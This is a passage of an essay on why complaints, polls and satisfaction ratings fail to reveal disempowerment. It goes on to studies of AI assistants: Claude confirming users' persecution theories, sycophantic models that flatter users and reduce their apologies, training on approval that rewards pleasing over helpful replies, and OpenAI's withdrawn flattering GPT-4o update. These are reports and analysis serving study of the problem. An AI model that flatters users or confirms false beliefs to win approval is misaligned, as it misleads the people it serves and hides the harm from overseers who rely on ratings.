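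The council cannot work out from the complaints how many people it has underpaid. It would get 24 complaints if the system underpaid 1,000 tenants and 30% of them noticed, but also if it underpaid 15,000 and 2% noticed. Trends can mislead too. If the number of underpaid tenants doubles to 2,000 while the share who notice drops to 10%, perhaps because tenants now let an assistant do their sums, complaints fall to 16 and an official could honestly report an improvement.

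A better complaints form would help only with claiming. If 2% of tenants notice the error, doubling the share of aggrieved tenants who complain would produce about three complaints. A letter that explained each payment clearly enough for 30% to notice the error would produce 24. Felstiner and colleagues raise a similar concern about small claims courts and legal aid, which help people who already have a dispute and may leave everyone else further behind.

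What people have recently seen or heard can also change how many of them object. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026) describes an experiment in China that showed participants short videos about a proposed Public Security Law. Nationalist videos lowered the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, and critical videos raised it by 6.6. The reported relative changes imply a share of about 11% in the control group, so willingness ranged from under 7% to about 18% for the same proposed law. It is unclear whether the videos changed what people thought of the law or only whether they would say so.

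AI may make blaming harder too. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a complaint against nobody in particular, such as one about the weather or inflation. In the gradual scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, competition pushes every institution to rely on AI, and people could come to see their loss of influence as nobody's fault. A shopkeeper might dislike that no human at her bank, her wholesaler or the tax office can change a decision, but each institution could tell her, perhaps truthfully, that it had to rely on AI.

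Most of the underpaid tenants would object as soon as they learned about the error. The contented teacher, however, already knows that the system runs her affairs and does not regard this as an injury. Felstiner and colleagues count an experience as injurious if the person dislikes or disapproves of it, and they admit that identifying injuries nobody has noticed means adopting someone's definition of what is injurious. By her own definition, the teacher has no injury to name, so better information would bring in complaints from the tenants but probably not from her.

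### Leaving instead of complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that dissatisfied people can leave, which he called *exit*, as well as complain, which he called *voice*. A shopkeeper whose customers never complain can still learn from falling sales that they are dissatisfied.

Leaving can weaken complaint. Hirschman's best-known example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most switched to lorries, and the railway's managers could tolerate their departure because the government covered the financial losses. Hirschman also noticed that departures don't reveal a fault that every firm shares, because each firm gains its rivals' unhappy customers about as fast as it loses its own. If every bank in a town stopped letting customers appeal to a human, those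 who minded could move from bank to bank for years without any bank seeing an unusual number of departures.

Exit and voice both fail in the teacher's case, because she has no wish to complain and could not leave if she wanted to. The company's records show a loyal customer who never writes in. Her loyalty would be some evidence that the arrangement suited her if she could leave in an afternoon and knew it, but then she would also have kept a good deal of control.

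### Why do powerless people stay quiet?

Political scientists have long argued about why people who seem to have plenty to complain about stay silent. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes described three dimensions of power. A powerful group can win open conflicts over decisions, keep a subject off the agenda so that nobody gets to decide on it, or shape what other people want so that they have no grievance. Lukes thought the third dimension was the most insidious because it prevents conflict from arising at all.

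It is also the hardest to demonstrate, since people with nothing to complain about would be just as quiet. Lukes therefore looked for evidence of what people would otherwise have done, drawing on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two polluted steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, where several companies operated, acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962 even though the company hardly campaigned on the subject. The comparison suggests that the company's power contributed to Gary's silence, but it does not show that anyone there had come to like the smoke, since they may have kept quiet because they worried about their jobs.

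John Gaventa made a longer study of this kind in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), about a coal valley on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company held most of the land, and the residents were poor and seldom protested. Gaventa traced their silence to the company's arrival in the late nineteenth century and to later defeats, including failed miners' strikes in the early 1930s. He argued that people who keep losing stop trying, and that in time they may stop believing anyone could change their situation. In the 1970s, some residents began to organise over land, taxes and strip mining with outside help. This fits Gaventa's account, but people who had been angry all along and were waiting for a chance would also have organised.

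James Scott thought that quiet people were usually angry. Between 1978 and 1980 he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters had recently taken away much of the work that poorer villagers depended on. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) reports that these villagers were polite to the landowners in public but called the rich greedy in private. They also worked slowly and stole small amounts of rice, and groups of women tried to avoid planting for farmers who had hired the machines. In a later book, Scott argued that observers who see only how powerless people behave in front of the powerful tend to mistake caution for consent.

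This is a serious objection to Lukes, and it should worry anyone who infers contentment from a lack of complaints. But Scott's villagers were not content. In the toy model, their control had fallen and their expectations had not, so their true satisfaction was low. Scott could find this out because the villagers trusted him enough to talk, and because rice went missing. Anonymous interviews and patient fieldwork can uncover discontent that people conceal, but someone who sincerely accepts her position will say the same thing in private as in public, and there will be no covert resistance, such as theft, to discover.

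Sincere contentment is hard to prove, because a researcher who finds no hidden anger may simply not have won people's trust. Scott allowed that domination might produce real acceptance under extreme conditions, where people are isolated from one another, closely watched, and have nowhere to talk freely. Comfortable AI users live in very different conditions, but those who take most of their troubles to an assistant may have fewer conversations in which they discover that their neighbours share a grievance.

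### Can better polling uncover the truth?

Pollsters who suspect that respondents are afraid can use a *list experiment*. They divide people at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless items, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Everybody says only how many items they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item, although no individual has revealed an opinion on it.

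In a January 2015 survey described in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), Russians who saw a list of three politicians other than Vladimir Putin supported 1.11 of them on average. Those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

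By 2021 the gap had grown to around 20 points, possibly because repression had taught people to hide their opposition. But Frye and colleagues also tested politicians about whom Russians had little reason to lie, including Fidel Castro and the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

| Experiment | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
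| June 2021, lists of politicians | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021, list of politicians | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2022, list of statements | Putin | 84% | 55% | 29 |
| June 2022, list of statements | Castro | 54% | 23% | 31 |

Brezhnev and Castro lost about as much support as Putin did, most likely because people undercount when a list gets longer, an effect Frye and colleagues call *artificial deflation*. They could not determine how popular Putin really was, but they thought it more plausible that the polls were roughly right than that much of his support was fake.

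The largest estimates of concealment in this literature come from China. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, ran two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. When they asked directly in June, 94% supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% thought the government worked for the people, and 86% thought China's system of government was better than any other they could think of. In the list experiments, these figures fell to 65–70%, about 65% and just over 50%. On average, people seemed to overstate their support by 28.5 points. Carter and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of repression, and they regard even the lower figures as upper limits on real support, since respondents may have worried about online surveillance.

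The Russian results are a reason for caution here. The Chinese lists also consisted of statements, and the average gap is close to the 31-point gap for Castro, which probably had nothing to do with fear. Careless answers can also distort the estimates. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a three-item list and 2 on a four-item list, a difference of 0.5, so random answers pull every estimate towards 50%. Carter and colleagues checked for this, and leaving out inattentive respondents made little difference.

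In the list experiments, the researchers also found that nearly 40% of people agreed that they would not protest because they were afraid of the consequences. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason. Undercounting cannot easily explain this gap, because it would have made the list figure too low, so some of the fear is probably real.

Other researchers have also found concealment in autocracies. Carter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average. In *Solid support or secret dissent?*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians online and concluded that a significant share were probably hiding their views on the war in Ukraine. Polls in such countries should therefore be adjusted downward for preference falsification, though nobody can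 say with much confidence how large the adjustment should be.

Preference falsification, however common, involves only people who say one thing and think another. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, propose a statistical method for sorting respondents into true supporters, candid non-supporters and people who falsify their preferences. A perfect version of the method would correctly classify someone who has happily given up any say in politics as a true supporter.

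### High marks for a government nobody can vote out

*Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports the results of the longest-running independent survey of Chinese citizens' satisfaction with their government. A Chinese polling firm conducted more than 31,000 face-to-face interviews for Harvard's Ash Center in eight waves between 2003 and 2016. Over that period, satisfaction with the central government rose from 86.1% to 93.1%, and satisfaction with township governments, the level closest to daily life, rose from 43.6% to 70.2%.

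Fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2003, 52% of respondents told interviewers they were dissatisfied with their township government, which shows that many people were willing to criticise at least their local officials. Some of the increase in satisfaction also has a material cause. The share of rural villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% in 2005 to 82.8% in 2011. People were also more satisfied where the local government spent a larger share of its budget on education, health and welfare.

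The survey may therefore have measured satisfaction with the government's performance fairly accurately, but it gave no information about citizens' power. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Xi Jinping, who took over in late 2012, centralised authority and weakened the institutions his predecessors had been building. Satisfaction with the central government was 91.8% in 2011 and 93.1% in 2016. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Saich (2020) acknowledged that satisfaction is not the same as legitimacy.

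Most respondents had never been able to vote the central government out, so their answers are better evidence about living without power than about losing it. In this respect, the respondents resemble Nussbaum's village women more than the teacher.

Published figures can also influence later ones. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) describes a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Russian voters. News of high turnout increased their trust in the government, and news of low turnout reduced it, mainly among government supporters and people who believed the elections were honest. A government that publicises evidence of its popularity may therefore become somewhat more popular without giving its citizens any more influence.

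### When a democracy declines

Democracies that became less democratic are a closer parallel to contented disempowerment. Researchers can study them by comparing opinion polls with ratings from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks experts on each country to score things like press freedom and the fairness of elections, then combines their scores using a statistical model that adjusts for some experts being stricter than others.

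V-Dem's ratings of Hungary fell steeply after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, and in 2020 the project announced that it no longer classified the country as a democracy. Yet Hungarians' satisfaction with the way democracy worked was considerably higher at the end of the decade than in 2009, when it was very low after a financial crisis and the leak of a speech in which a prime minister admitted lying to voters.

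The question about satisfaction with democracy is vague, and Hungarians may have been thinking of the economy or their dislike of the previous government. Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory found in 1997, using data from eleven European countries, that people who had voted for the winning side were more satisfied with democracy than those who had voted for the losers. Average satisfaction could therefore be high under a government that wins elections by a wide margin and then weakens the courts, because most voters are on the winning side.

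People do not necessarily accept such losses, though. In 2020, Christopher Claassen compared V-Dem's ratings with surveys of support for democracy as a system, rather than satisfaction with it, in 135 countries. When democracy declined, support for it tended to rise. If that is right, a poll that asks about support could detect the loss. But Yuehong Cassandra Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt reanalysed the data and found that the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero once they fully accounted for uncertainty in the measurements.

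Experts can be wrong as well. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often rulers lose elections, showed little sign of the worldwide democratic decline that expert ratings had recorded over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied that simple indicators miss the subtler ways rulers make elections unfair, and that they found little evidence of growing pessimism in the ratings.

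Little and Meng's argument is mostly about the world as a whole, and they accept that democracy has declined in particular countries. The argument matters here because expert ratings are one of the few independent checks on what citizens report. When the ratings fall and satisfaction does not, either the public has missed a real loss or the experts have reported one that didn't happen. Deciding which is true requires evidence about courts, newspapers and elections.

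### Who has to object before AI law takes effect?

The European Union's AI Act provides several ways for problems with AI systems to reach an authority. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The table shows the position in December 2026, along with an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

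| Channel | In force? | Who starts it | Must somebody feel wronged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a national authority (AI Act, Article 85) | Yes, where an authority exists | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | Somebody must suspect a breach |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Formally, but probably with little effect before December 2027 | The person affected | Yes |
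| Serious-incident report on a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 73) | Formally, but probably with little effect before December 2027 | The system's provider | No |
| Serious-incident report on a very capable general-purpose model (AI Act, Article 55) | Yes | The model's developer | No |
| Challenge to a fully automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes, since 2018 | The person affected | Yes |

Article 85 allows complaints from people who are not themselves affected, so a charity could complain on behalf of tenants who had noticed nothing. It could do little for the teacher unless the company had broken a rule, and the Act does not forbid a company from letting a willing customer become dependent on it. Complaints also need an authority to receive them. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed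 a national supervisor and had no route for complaints.

Article 86 depends most clearly on a sense of injury. A person can demand an explanation only if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects her and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The amending regulation did not change this article, but it delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right has little to apply to yet. Kowalski (2026) notes in *AI Act* that the classification guidelines were still in draft in August. Even after 2027, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

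The delay also affects naming. The postponed rules include the Article 26 duty on organisations to tell people when they use high-risk systems to make decisions about them, or to help make those decisions. For now, people have a right to ask how an AI system contributed to a decision, but the Act does not require anyone to tell them that it did. Since August, as Kowalski explains, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, but this would not help a tenant who never sees the program that calculated their benefit.

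Incident reporting does not depend on anyone complaining. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority, which can lead to an investigation and corrective measures. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the first test of that power in October.

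But companies have to report only certain kinds of harm. For high-risk systems, a serious incident means death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a retired woman can no longer manage her own money but is happy with that, it would not normally count as a serious incident. A provider also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and it would probably learn of something like the housing benefit error from complaints.

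Article 77 also allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, to obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. They can do this whenever they need the documents for their work, even if no one has complained. Under the amended article, their requests go through the national market surveillance authority, which can ask the company for the documents. An equality commission could in principle discover a problem that no customer had noticed or minded. At present it would find few records, because the duty to keep most of the relevant ones does not start until December 2027.

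## What do people's ratings of AI assistants miss?

Many AI assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies. Pressing one takes less effort than making a complaint, and the rating is much more specific than a life satisfaction score. The company can also receive the conversation with the rating, so researchers can see what people approved of.

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. People approved more often than usual of conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. How worrying this is depends on how the researchers defined and detected distortion.

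### What the researchers looked for

Sharma and colleagues call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, a man is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might subtly pressure him into putting economic needs first, although he cares more about the forest. Or he might ask it to draft his public comment because he is short of time, and then send something that does not express his view.

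This is different from losing power. By the study's definition, a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by his values. The satnav driver would probably not count as disempowered. Nor would the contented teacher of 80, as long as she understands that she cannot leave the system and truly values what it gives her. The definition leaves out structural power, but the study is relevant because it compares people's approval with a separate assessment of what was happening to them.

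A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the features of a conversation that make distortion possible. They distinguish three kinds.

- *Reality distortion potential*: the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them.
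- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, for instance by asking it again and again who is in the wrong in a relationship.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions or actions that express his values. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

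The potential for disempowerment can exist without harm. The researchers point out that a doctor has this potential too, because she controls a patient's access to medicines and much of his understanding of his illness. Whether she disempowers him depends on whether she acts in what he considers his best interest. They counted distortion as *actualised* only when the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

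### Searching 1.5 million conversations

The main sample was 1,499,397 conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment potential. It also graded four circumstances that might make matters worse: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The researchers then grouped similar conversations and had a model summarise each group.

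To check Opus's grades, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same grade in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step wrongly discarded about 12% of those that the full method rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers detected no actualised distortion of value judgments.

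Personal subjects carried much more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily.

These rates are rough. In the sample, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly graded one in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, about 550 of those 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. Other errors make the rates too low. The screening step missed some cases, and a user who regrets a message a week later may never return to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues think the actualised rates are probably lower bounds, and they warn against reading any of their figures as precise.

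### Why the ratings went up

The researchers studied ratings in a different set of over 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had chosen to rate. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings among flagged conversations with the baseline, the share across the whole set.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential (December sample) | Actualised (December sample) | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where distortion was actualised |
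|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None detected | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Users' low ratings of conversations that led them to act out of character partly follow from how the researchers found these cases. The researchers identified distorted actions largely by signs of regret, such as a user writing that he should have listened to his intuition, and someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The ratings therefore don't necessarily show that people forgive an assistant for misleading them but not for making them act out of character.

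False beliefs are different because a person can act on one without ever doubting it, and ratings seem to fall when users notice the harm. Most of the users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. A woman who has come to think her colleagues are spying on her may be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it.

The result for value judgments deserves little weight. The researchers found no clear case to test the classifier behind it, so nobody knows how often its flags in the ratings data were right.

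Invented numbers can illustrate what this means for anyone who monitors an assistant by its ratings. Suppose that users approve of 80% of all rated conversations. Among people who sent a message that they would disown if they understood its effects, 88% approve if they have not noticed the problem and 30% approve if they have. If one in ten notices, overall approval of these harmful conversations is

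0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 30% = 82.2%

which is still above the baseline. Approval falls below 80% only if about one in seven or more notice. As with the underpaid tenants, the figure that the company sees depends heavily on how many people recognise what has happened to them.

The high ratings may also have an innocent explanation. A man who gets help wording a letter to his estranged brother and likes the result may have delegated sensibly. Sharma and colleagues allow that their finding could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". As Anthropic emphasises in its summary, these users were mostly not passive victims, since they asked for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them without much objection. They may still have been wrong to ask, but an outsider should be slow to conclude that.

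The pattern was similar across subjects, so people's enjoyment of talking about relationships doesn't fully explain it. But users who press the rating buttons may differ from those who don't, and they probably press them most when a conversation is unusually good or bad. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Above all, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

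### Would people have preferred a franker reply?

Experiments can make that comparison. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter people too much. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

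In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each talked to an AI model about a real conflict in their lives. Some got a model that endorsed their behaviour, and the others got one that did not. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves as about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also thought the replies were better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute, read one reply about it and wrote a message to the other person. After a sycophantic reply, 50% of the messages contained an apology or admitted fault, compared with 75% after a non-sycophantic one.

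In one of those two experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who were told it came from an AI rated it lower for quality and trustworthiness, but it influenced them just as much. An adviser's ratings are therefore a poor guide to its influence, even when the ratings are low.

The experiments compared the sycophantic model with one that disapproved of the user, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more contrite. Nobody established who was to blame in the 800 conflicts either, and some of the users may not have owed anyone an apology.

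*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the earlier effect on people's judgment may be smaller than it looked, at least where the alternative is balanced advice.

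The same researchers also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who talked to an AI did so every other day, about topics such as relationships and habits. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Yet they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent no less time with others, so the change was apparently in how they felt about that time. One explanation is that talking to friends seems to take more effort when people are used to an AI that always understands them.

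People rated the product as a success while rating another part of their lives slightly worse. The gap was small, at 0.19 points, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. If this is a harm, a survey could detect it, but only by asking about something other than the product.

In another of their studies, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it was easy to talk to and understood them best, while those who picked the challenging model tended to say it gave objective advice. The people who preferred the sycophantic model had tried the alternatives and did not seem to confuse comfort with good advice, so their preference is harder to dismiss as ignorance. However, a short conversation with each model cannot show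 what people would think after relying on one for a year.

More flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of one OpenAI model by giving it different instructions, and assigned about 400 people to discuss public policy or improve an email with one of them. The table shows how often three of the versions stuck to the truth on a standard test when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. It omits the mildly sycophantic version because the other three are enough to show the problem.

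| Version | Correct under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Higher |
| Told to agree as much as possible | 8.7% | Not detectably different from the version with no instructions |

A company that looked only at ratings could not have told the second version from the third, and would have had a reason to avoid the first. However, the participants did not see the test questions, and many of their conversations may have given the models no chance to abandon a correct answer. Participants also changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they had, and their final emails were about equally good. With around fifty people per version in each study, though, the researchers could have missed moderate differences.

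Ratings can also change once people have had time to think. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users rated 71 conversations again about two days later. Only trust ratings shifted detectably, and most of the changes were downward. The shift was barely statistically significant, but it fits the pattern in the Claude data, where approval drops once people have seen the outcome of a conversation.

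### Advice that people follow

Someone may rate an assistant highly and never do what it suggests. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues therefore asked people what they had done (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). In a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal matters reported following its advice. More than 60% reported following it even when it was high-stakes.

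The conversations did not measurably improve people's lives. Discussing a personal problem slightly lowered wellbeing straight afterwards compared with chatting about hobbies, and after two to three weeks the two groups did not differ. Yet people who had followed the advice rated its benefit to their wellbeing about one point higher on a 5-point scale than people who had not.

Luettgau and colleagues found the same one-point difference among people who had talked about hobbies and followed whatever advice came up. A company that surveyed only the users who came for personal advice would miss this, and could publish the difference as evidence that its advice works. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or people who act on suggestions may be more cheerful about the results. Either way, the rating doesn't show whether advice on personal problems was worth having.

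The trial does not show that anybody lost control. People reported their own behaviour and had only one conversation, and the advice was mostly sensible. The researchers judged that 0.09% of the model's messages might have contained harmful advice, and their filter stopped those from reaching anyone. Following good advice is often reasonable. People also use some judgment about which AI advice to follow. In the trial, they were somewhat less likely to follow advice about what they considered their most severe problems, though 62% still did. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it gave bad reasons.

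Longer exposure has not produced clear benefits either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people, adjusting a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. According to *Who's in Charge?*, neither these trials nor those of Luettgau and colleagues found any discernible long-term benefit to people's wellbeing or psychosocial health. A lack of benefit does not imply harm, but if people keep returning to a companion that does them no lasting good, its popularity is weak evidence that it helps them.

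### Explaining a choice one did not make

Satisfaction ratings assume that people know what they wanted and whether they got it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues questioned this in a 2023 experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

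Such a user could sincerely rate the assistant as helpful and say that the finished post expresses her own view, and by then it may. Her rating cannot show whether the assistant helped her express that view or gave it to her.

Psychologists found something similar in 2005, when Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In a few trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

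The same effect occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. When they went over the answers together, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. In a later experiment by the same group, people who wrongly believed they had picked a face became more likely to pick it when they saw the pair again.

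Suppose the retired teacher tells her savings system that she wants to avoid risk, and it presents a fairly risky portfolio as the one she asked for. She might fluently explain why it suits her and rate the service 9. Comparing her explanation with an informed outsider's, as Colburn suggests, would help, provided somebody had recorded what she first said. The analogy is limited, because a swap between two similar faces is easier to miss than one between two pensions, and no experiment of this kind shows that people are wrong about most of their choices.

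What people hear about a product in advance also affects their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work on three tasks with one of six AI models. Beforehand, each person saw a web page that described the model accurately, exaggerated its ability or understated it. Even after people had used the model, their ratings tended to follow the description.

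Here a flattering description made people easier to please, whereas in the theory of satisfaction with city services, high expectations make them harder to please. In both cases, quality is hard to infer from ratings because they depend on expectations that somebody else may have set.

### When approval becomes the target

Developers use people's ratings to judge an assistant, and they also use people's preferences to train it. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a *preference model* to predict which reply they would choose. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Developers now use other signals, including written principles, but human feedback is still important.

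Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained in a 2019 essay how this could go wrong on a large scale. Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to raise their reported life satisfaction than to help them live well. At first, raising the measures also improves what people care about. As systems get better at raising the measures, they increasingly do so without that improvement. People may not notice, because they use the same measures to check whether things are going well.

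A small model shows how approval can rise while something else falls. Let each possible reply have a helpfulness H and a pleasingness P. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other. Users rate a reply at

R = H + P

Suppose the developers generate 32 replies to a question and keep the one with the highest rating. The highest of 32 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of R is √2, so the reply they keep has an average rating of about 2.93. On average, H and P each contribute half of this, or about 1.46.

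Choosing by ratings has therefore made the replies more helpful, which is why developers do it. But suppose that each point of pleasingness also lowers the user's ability to judge the matter for herself by half a point. The winning reply then lowers that ability by about 0.73 points, and the ratings do not measure the loss. If pleasingness had no such side effect, the same procedure would leave her ability unchanged. Whether training on approval disempowers people thus depends on how closely the approved features are linked to the harmful ones, and researchers can measure that link.

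Sharma and colleagues had a model write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that did so most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported disempowerment. For example, if a user asked for a moral verdict, simply giving one counted as disempowering, but helping her consult her own values did not.

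The researchers then used a standard preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best of an increasing number of replies, up to all 32. With more replies to choose from, the model would pick disempowering ones more often if it favoured them and less often if it opposed them. It showed no strong preference either way. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one model that always picked a disempowering reply when it could and one that always avoided them.

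This result is more reassuring than the thumbs-up data. It gives no sign that the preference model steered Claude strongly towards disempowerment, but the model did not reliably steer Claude away either, so any tendency the assistant already had would remain. The researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured, because the 360 conversations were artificial and deliberately difficult and the judge was inconsistent. Picking the best of 32 replies is also a fairly weak form of optimisation. Training the assistant itself can optimise more strongly and might produce replies unlike any of the 32.

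In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were good.

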